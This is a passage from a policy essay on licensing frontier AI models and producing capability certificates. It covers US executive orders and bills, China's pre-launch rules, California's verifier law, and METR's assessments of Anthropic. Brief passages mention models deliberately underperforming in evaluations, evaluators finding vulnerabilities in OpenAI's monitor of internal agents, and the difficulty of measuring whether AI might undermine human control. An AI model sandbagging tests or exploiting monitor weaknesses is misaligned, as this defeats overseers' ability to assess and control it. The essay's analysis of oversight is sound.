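or 0.05 per cent. The agency should refuse if it thinks the chance of disaster is greater than one in 2,000.

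The assessment must count only the probability of harm that release adds. If an equally capable model is already on sale, refusing a second one prevents little harm. Likewise, the benefit to count is only what society loses through refusal, which may be a few months' use if the developer can fix the problem and reapply.

A company weighing the same decision by itself will accept more risk, which is the economic case for letting somebody else decide. Suppose it would gain the whole $50 million but could lose at most $10 billion before going bankrupt. Its break-even probability would be 0.5 per cent, ten times society's. For any risk between the two figures, the company would release the model even though society would be better off if it did not.

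The break-even probability is very sensitive to the harm, H. It is 5 per cent when H is $1 billion, the damage threshold in the draft bill that Politico obtained from Anthropic.

Nobody can measure a probability as small as 0.05 per cent by counting accidents. After n comparable releases without a disaster, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the probability of disaster is below about 3/n, so it would take about 6,000 harmless releases to show that it is below 0.05 per cent. The agency therefore has to rely on tests and judgement, and the quality of the tests can determine whether it makes sense to approve anything.

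Suppose nine in ten models of a certain kind are harmless, and the tenth has a 1 per cent chance of causing the $100 billion harm. The average risk is then 0.1 per cent, so without a test the agency should refuse them all. A perfect test would let it approve the nine harmless models, for an average gain of $45 million per application. If the test misses half of the dangerous models, the average benefit is $47.5 million but the average expected harm is $50 million, so the agency would do better to refuse every application than to rely on the test.

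### What the applicant must prove

US drug law requires a manufacturer to supply "substantial evidence" that a drug works, from adequate and well-controlled studies, and to show that it is safe for its intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs the drug's benefits against its risks, so it may approve a cancer drug with severe side effects. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, must show by analysis and testing that its design meets the one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures, and cannot offset a higher risk by making the aircraft more useful.

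AI developers cannot yet meet either standard. A clinical trial samples patients who resemble future patients, but an attacker will look for uses of a model that the testers did not try. An aircraft engineer can combine the known failure rates of components, but a trained model has no comparable components. AI licensing could still adopt the burden of proof used in both industries, where a gap in the evidence counts against the applicant. A law that lets an agency block only those models it can show to be dangerous puts the burden on the agency. Because the evidence is now so thin, the choice of who bears the burden could decide most cases.

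### The US government's voluntary review

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a licensing system in September 2023. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body, which would license them on condition that they managed risks, tested models before deployment and reported incidents. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Congress has not enacted either plan.

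The Trump administration took up the subject in 2026 as a cybersecurity matter, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026). Some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks objected. On 2 June he signed a version that BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes as scaled back.

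That version is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model under development qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners, who can get the model well before the public does.

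The order rules out using its review provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so developers need no permission under them. It also gives developers no rights they could enforce in court, so a company that disagrees with the agency's finding cannot appeal it.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government imposed a licence by another route, export controls. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that night that the company had disabled both models for everyone because it could not serve only Americans at short notice. The ban extended to foreigners living in the United States and working for Anthropic, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).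 Export law treats giving such people access to controlled technology as an export.

The department withdrew the controls on 30 June after Anthropic worked with officials on security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that a licence was "no longer required". The United States had therefore had a licensing requirement for two named models for 18 days. Of the seven steps, it began with suspension. There was no application and no published standard for frontier models, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objects that Anthropic received no due process. He accepts that the decision may have been justified, but objects that officials had to improvise with powers that Congress had not designed for AI.

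After that, companies had good reason to think the voluntary review was not entirely optional. DW reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) described pressure on Meta to join the other companies submitting models. The subtitle of *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the framework voluntary "with mandatory implications".

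The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Developers who cannot read the standard cannot use it to guide a training run, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it equally.

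The administration's other initiative relies on the companies. On 29 September the president and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train frontier models should have internal controls on capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to internal models. But it creates no legal duties, and it gives no one outside a company the power to refuse permission to train, use or release a model. Deutscher notes that the signatories already followed several of its practices.

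President Trump called the AI "constitution" "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Its only concession to those who want more is a vague reference to possible future laws.

### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. On 23 July, they and four co-sponsors introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Congress moves at tech pace* covers this history.

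The FRONTIER Act would cover models above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that the Commerce Department could change by regulation. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents. The very largest would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the department. The bill would not require permission for the models themselves.

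Bullock found the same limit in the June draft. CAISI could penalise a developer that failed to hire an auditor or withheld records, but a developer that hired an auditor and provided its records might not have to act on the auditor's criticisms. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the penalty for a violation would be $1 million. Trahan's office told critics that it might strengthen this part of the draft.

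The draft would preempt, or block, state laws about AI development for three years. It defines development to include evaluating a model and deciding before deployment whether it meets a safety or capability threshold, which is nearly everything a state licensing agency would do. States would keep some power over what happens after deployment, but Bullock expects courts to judge a law by its effect, not its label. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because its effect was to regulate slaughterhouses. A state that banned the sale of models trained without its approval would probably lose in court for the same reason.

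*America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, by Obernolte and Trahan in Bloomberg Government, defends a single national framework on the ground that AI risks do not stop at state lines. Bullock considers the federal provisions in their draft the best so far, but would not pass it as written. The draft would stop states from responding from 2027 through 2029 to risks that may have grown a great deal by then, in exchange for a federal law that can't clearly stop a dangerous model.

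The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

California's AB 1, introduced in December 2026 alongside SB 27, would go further. Newsweek reports that developers would have to assess severe risks before internal use as well as release, that the state would assign evaluators to large developers, and that its Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. The federal draft would probably override a state law like this.

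### Amodei's outline

Anthropic has asked for a stronger federal power since June. It proposed testing modelled on aircraft certification, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed. OpenAI had published a rival plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block anything.

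Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extends the idea to training. He rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but wants legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes how licensing would work in practice. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. The government could block an internal training run as well as a release. Amodei wants a qualified agency to stop models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security. He prefers this to a cap on research compute because it rewards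 developers for making models safer. Parekh calls the combination "something close to a license to train".

The comparison is fair, but a company could start a training run without consent and continue unless the agency intervened. The plan would therefore be faster than an approval system but depend more on the agency noticing a problem in time, which is presumably why Amodei also wants evaluators inside the companies.

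The speed limit resembles SB 27's delay, but would apply only to a significantly more capable model. Amodei suggests that the law require a delay of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, Parekh reports, and describes its voluntary measures as experiments. It has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. Its 14-day delay is awkward for a company asking others to accept at least 60, though waiting puts a company behind its rivals only if they don't wait too.

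Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, which conflicts with the draft Great American AI Act. In an essay published the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits on capability but gave government no role in enforcing them.

### What China requires before launch

China already checks models before the public can use them. Article 17 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Separate rules on algorithms require a company to file within ten working days of starting the service, so formally this is registration. In practice it works as approval before release, because the Cyberspace Administration of China and its local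 offices examine the model, and companies wait for the filing to succeed before they launch.

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, published by China's cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024, sets the technical standard for the assessment. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer.

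A developer can tell in advance whether it will pass, whereas an American company cannot do so under the White House framework. But the 31 risks mainly concern a chatbot's output, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass and still be very good at hacking. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover models kept inside a company.

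| Measure | Can an authority stop a model? | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework | Yes, by refusing a licence | Outline from 2023 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Yes, if the developer skips federal testing | Introduced 2025, not passed |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | In force; framework unpublished |
| White House Accord | No | Signed; voluntary |
| Great American AI Act | Not clearly | Discussion draft |
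| FRONTIER Act | Not clearly | In committee |
| Amodei's outline | Yes, including during training | Proposal |
| California AB 1 | Yes, by emergency order | Introduced |
| China's Interim Measures | Yes, before public launch | In force |

### Who would write the rules

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage. Dave Karpf similarly argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that every part of Amodei's first essay on pacing benefits Anthropic, because it would require rivals to adopt practices that Anthropic already follows.

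The two critics want opposite remedies. Sacks fears that the government will license the leading companies and shut out start-ups, while Karpf fears that it will do too little and leave outside evaluators able to work only as long as a company allows it. Karpf points out that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the law requires banks to admit them and punishes banks that misbehave. Without similar legal powers, he expects evaluators to eventually apply for better-paid jobs at the companies they watch.

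Karpf's objection applies more to the voluntary steps of September than to the November outline, which asks for legislation and a government power to block. Sacks's objection still holds, because a licence can protect incumbents even if its author means well. Limiting the rules to the largest developers, as Amodei proposes, would spare start-ups most of the cost. Anthropic would still have influence over the tests, and the best protection against that is for an agency to write them with advice from several companies and from people who work for none.

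### Delay, expertise and open weights

Even a 30-day review could matter, because Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A wait of 60 to 90 days could use up a third to a half of a six-month lead. If every American developer faces the same wait, their order does not change much. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible, but it does not apply to progress that Chinese laboratories make on their own. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, accepts short delays to finish safety tests.

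He is more worried that agencies will struggle to hire people who understand the models. The Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million a year, about what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a day. Bullock draws the opposite conclusion from the same shortage, arguing that expertise takes years to build, so a government that may need it soon should start now with modest duties such as licensing auditors.

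Congressman Sam Liccardo doubts that more staff would solve the problem. In *AI Doesn't Need a Regulator. It Needs a Referee*, published by his office, he argues that traditional regulation cannot contain AI's risks because nobody understands neural networks well enough for tests to be reliable. If he is right, an approval may reassure people without making them safer. But poor tests do not make release less risky. In the worked example, the agency with a bad test should have refused more often. Liccardo's argument equally supports narrower releases that a developer can reverse.

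Models with downloadable weights cannot be recalled, as Meta's LLaMA showed in 2023. The agency can suspend a hosted service, but once people have copied the weights, suspension and most licence conditions have no effect. It must therefore judge an open release by what users could do after removing the safeguards, and it cannot undo a mistaken approval. This makes licensing hardest on open developers, many of them smaller than the frontier companies. The agency could reduce this burden by approving a hosted version first and the weights later, after seeing what the model can do in use. It could not stop people in its own country from downloading a model that a foreign company had published.

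### The power to refuse

A government that can block a model could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic was exposed to this risk in June. Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", and Bullock notes that much of the commentary on the Fable order was speculation about the administration's motives. Officials may have acted purely on the security evidence, but with no published standard and no hearing, outsiders had little way to tell.

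Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set by statute. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces the statement. In his November outline, Amodei likewise asked for a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions.

Written reasons, deadlines and appeals would make a government's misuse of licensing power slower and easier to see. They would not stop a determined government, and courts usually defer to officials on national security. Refusing to pass a licensing law does not remove the danger of misuse either, because the administration suspended two models in June without one.

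## How a capability certificate is produced and what it claims

A capability certificate is an assessor's signed statement of what a model can do, with the supporting evidence. An agency needs this information before it can approve or block the model. Frontier AI has no standard form of certificate yet. The closest existing documents are reviews by groups such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually admit outside assessors under one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence what the assessors examine, when they do it and what they publish.

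### The parts of a certificate

Take the licensing example again, in which a developer wants to release a model with strong hacking skills and must show that it will not enable an unskilled person to break into a hospital's network. A certificate for that model might look like this:

| Part | What the assessor writes |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Version 3.1, identified by a fingerprint of its weights, with safeguards on, a command line and web access |
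| Threat | A person with no hacking skills tries to reach a hospital's patient records |
| Claim | Novices using the model made 60 attempts on simulated hospital networks, and none succeeded |
| Access | Four weeks with the model, with and without safeguards; interviews with engineers; no access to training data |
| Evidence | Complete records of all the attempts and of the preparation for them |
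| Confidence | 95 per cent that the success rate in such tests is below 5 per cent, if the attempts were independent |
| Expiry | Six months after signing |
| Void if | The developer retrains the model, gives it new tools, weakens a safeguard or allows more computing per task |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. Without it, a developer could have one version tested and sell another under the same name. The assessor lists the tools because they change what the same weights can do. The entry on safeguards is equally important because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of it. A result with safeguards on therefore gives the agency little evidence of what would happen if somebody removed them.

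The last two entries deal with different kinds of change. The developer controls the changes that void the certificate, and the expiry date covers all others, such as users finding better ways to instruct the model or hospitals replacing their software. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. They also propose periodic deep reviews, new reviews after a release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Deciding which updates should void the certificate will be hard for companies that update their products constantly. If every small update voids it, the model will hardly ever have a valid certificate, but if the developer decides which updates are small, the condition will do little to constrain the developer.

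METR already publishes some of these parts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) review the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. They state at the start that they relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and that their work was relatively lightweight. They add that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but made no redactions. Readers can tell from these statements that METR was checking Anthropic's reasoning, not running its own tests.

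### Followed, not found, absent

Readers of certificates often confuse three claims: that the developer followed a process, that the assessor did not find a capability, and that the model does not have it.

An assessor can use records and interviews to establish with near certainty that a developer followed its process, for example that it ran every test in its safety framework before release. But this reveals little about the model. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Digital Trust Council, argues that responsible-AI work in general has the same problem, because it mostly documents the steps a company took and not their results.

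An assessor who reports "we did not find the capability" is describing a past test, and the statement remains true even if someone else finds the capability a week later. Inferring that the model lacks the capability is justified only if the test would probably have revealed it, which depends on how hard the assessor tried and how well the tasks matched the threat. A press release that calls a model "independently tested for cyber risk" can lead readers to assume the capability is absent, when the assessor may have established only that the developer ran some tests.

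An assessor can also reject the argument for a claim without rejecting the claim. In May, for example, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report had said about AI-driven research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, the way it framed its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

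Assessors cannot yet say much about whether some threats are absent. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies make no standardised claims about this that an auditor could confirm or refute. Hacking is easier to certify because an attempt to reach patient records, for example, either succeeds or fails.

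### From threat model to signature

The assessor begins with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and how. In the hospital case, an attacker has to find a way in, take control of a machine, move through the network and reach the records. The assessor asks which of these stages an unskilled person could not manage alone, because that is where help from a model adds most to the risk.

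The next decision is what to measure. Letting the model attack the simulated networks alone is cheap and easy to repeat. Testing novices who use the model is slower but more closely resembles the threat, and a second group attempting the same tasks with only a search engine helps show how much the model adds. If three people in the first group succeed and two in the second, the model has probably added little. If nobody in the first group succeeds, the comparison hardly matters.

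Before testing starts, the assessor writes down the number of attempts, the definition of success and the pass mark. Otherwise the assessor might be tempted to stop after a good run or to decide later that a partial success does not count. The tasks should also be new and private, since the model may have learned the solutions to published tasks during training.

The assessor then has to elicit the model's full ability by improving its instructions, connecting suitable tools and giving it enough time. If the assessor makes too little effort, a failed task doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Some models may also underperform deliberately. This stage can take longer than the test itself.

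After the test, somebody has to read the records of the failed attempts. Suppose the novices made 64 attempts and none succeeded, but the simulated network crashed during four of them. Those four are not evidence that the model lacks the ability, so the assessor should discard them under a rule written in advance and report 60 attempts.

Finally, the assessor drafts the certificate and shows it to the developer before signing it. Brundage and colleagues think companies should get a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, without being able to influence the conclusions.

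### What 60 failures can rule out

If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with n failures, set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

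Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval after n trials without a success, and it is the limit used for releases in the licensing example.

| Failures without a success | Upper limit on the success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |

The first row uses the exact formula, because the approximation is poor for so few attempts. The last row is the break-even figure from that example, and it is just as impractical here, because it would require observing 6,000 novices attack 6,000 hospital networks.

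A limit of 5 per cent is also less reassuring than it sounds, because attackers can try again. Someone who succeeds 5 per cent of the time and attacks 50 hospitals has a 92 per cent chance of getting into at least one. At 1 per cent, it is still about 39 per cent. An agency should therefore judge the limit by the number of attempts it expects.

A single success would raise the limit only from 5 per cent to just under 8, but it would completely change the certificate because the assessor could no longer claim to have found nothing.

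### Why tests are rarely independent or representative

The rule of three assumes that each attempt adds new information. Suppose the assessor could afford to build only six networks and ran ten attempts on each. If one attempt fails because a network has no weakness that the model recognises, the other nine will probably fail for the same reason. A standard correction from survey statistics gives the effective number of attempts:

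effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of attempts on each network and r is the correlation between their results, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With r = 0.5,

60 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 11

so the 60 attempts are worth about 11, and the upper limit rises from 5 per cent to about 24. With r = 1 they are worth only six, and the limit is 39 per cent.

Worse, if every attempt failed, the assessor cannot estimate r from the results, because there is no variation to analyse. Using 60 different networks would help, but all the attempts would still share one model, one set of tools and one assessor's ideas about how to use them, so a poor choice of tools could make all 60 fail together.

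The attempts should also resemble the attacks that matter, but nobody has a list of future attacks to sample from. Simulated networks often have no staff watching for intruders, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is, while short time limits make it look less dangerous. Real attackers also look for the most poorly defended hospital, whereas the assessor probably simulated typical ones. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that testing a model in isolation leaves out who uses it, for what purpose and under what supervision.

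The certificate's 95 per cent therefore covers only chance variation in that test. Whether the test was a good one is a matter of the assessor's judgement, and is usually the larger source of doubt. An honest assessor would report the two uncertainties separately.

### Levels of assurance

A certificate's value also depends on what the assessor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear to readers.

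- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. The paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, so the auditor can draw conclusions about risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
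- **AAL-3** would require the auditor to take still less for granted, and to look at the full range of the company's systems, processes and risks.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company.

The two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so no auditor can honestly certify that a frontier developer is hiding nothing important. The hospital certificate would probably be at AAL-1, because the assessor trusted the developer to supply the model it planned to sell and to report the safeguards accurately.

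A level measures the strength of the checking, so a higher level does not mean a safer model. An auditor at AAL-2 might conclude that a model is dangerous, while one at AAL-1 concludes that a similar model is harmless.

Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to model internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff, with more access for audits at higher levels. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them. They also want audits to cover whole companies, including models kept for internal use, which a certificate for one product would miss.

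### The case for certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want something broader. They argue that companies which invest in safety cannot prove it to customers, so the market does not reward them. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after the used-car trade, where buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad discount them all and honest sellers cannot charge for quality. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. In it, 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

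They argue that disclosure does not solve this problem and can make it worse. A company that documents its model's weaknesses helps regulators, competitors and people who might sue it, which it could avoid by keeping quiet. Readers also cannot check voluntary disclosures. An independent certificate could help with both difficulties, because an outsider would verify the claims and customers could compare them.

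The paper would base certificates on real-world outcomes, including evidence that a system does good, and would continue checks after release. This works for an AI system that helps hospital staff schedule operations, because a certifier can compare waiting times and errors before and after its introduction. When the concern is a dangerous capability, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, an agency can't wait for outcomes, because the outcome is the attack it wants to prevent. It needs a statement before release, and tests are the main evidence available then. Monitoring after release is still useful, since an incident should void a certificate stating that such incidents were unlikely.

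### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment that shows how much access an outsider can now get and how little of the evidence may reach the public. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI systems doing AI research. It was therefore certifying a claim about a company's rate of progress, which is harder to define than a model's ability to break into a network.

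Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. According to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the data also included measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

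METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal capability index. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

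METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it had removed secrets that might help its competitors move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

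The redactions affect METR's conclusions unequally. A reader can examine the index and decide that progress has probably accelerated, although the public figures alone leave a factor of two in some doubt. The 80 per cent is harder to check because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is behind most of the continuing acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, so even a well-informed reader has to trust METR on that question.

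A twofold acceleration also matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that in its public report in August, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic was less certain. It gave a central estimate of just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

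METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. The public August report alone did not show how close the estimate was.

METR was to examine how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. A cap on the share of compute used for research, such as the one in SB 27, would depend on this kind of check.

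Anthropic had good reason to keep some of this secret, because describing its best methods could help rivals catch up and make the race harder to slow. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, and publishing only a redacted version. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Either approach would let someone outside METR and Anthropic judge whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion.

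### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish the results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

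A visiting assessor sees a model once, probably at a time the developer chose. An embedded assessor can tell when a certificate has lapsed, because they can notice when the developer retrains the model or starts using it internally. They can also ask about evidence that the company did not think to offer. These advantages depend on staying long enough. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Their finding covered the system as it stood up to 21 July. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI later said it had repaired the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but that METR has not verified this. The evaluators could have checked the repairs if they had still been at OpenAI.

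### California's law on verifiers

California has begun to decide who may call themselves qualified to do this work. Governor Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, creates a category of "independent verification organization", an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing the methods for doing so.

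By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish the application requirements and criteria. It must also decide by then how to suspend or remove a verifier that, for example, misrepresents something in an audit report or has a conflict of interest. Applicants must show technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess, and describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. A verifier may accept market-rate payment from those companies, but not payment that depends on the result.

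The law certifies assessors, not models, and the agency must state prominently that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. Developers do have one legal reason to use it, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a standard under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

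SB 813 would do little about redactions like Anthropic's in METR's assessment. Its redaction rule covers the annual report in which a verifier describes its own methods, governance and funding, but not the audits, where Anthropic's redactions would fall. A verifier that removes information from the annual report must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can, and keep the full version for five years.

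An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and one for systems that substantially exceed it, according to a July committee analysis for the California Assembly. The enacted law has neither the commission nor the two tiers, so a buyer will not automatically know from a designated verifier's certificate which standard the model met. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with its own standards for independence and transparency, CIO Dive reports.

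The governor soon came to see a voluntary scheme as inadequate. Nine days after signing SB 813, he issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), citing AI agents that had hacked other companies, sometimes without anyone noticing for months. The order brought the deadline for the verifier criteria forward by eight months, to 1 May 2027. He also asked the agency for advice on requiring large developers to have designated verifiers on site and to get their safety frameworks and risk assessments independently verified.

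The agency answered on 18 November in a report written with the help of four outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the report. The state would set baseline standards itself, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The certificate would then be mandatory for developers rather than an optional purchase.

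### AB 1 and state-assigned evaluators

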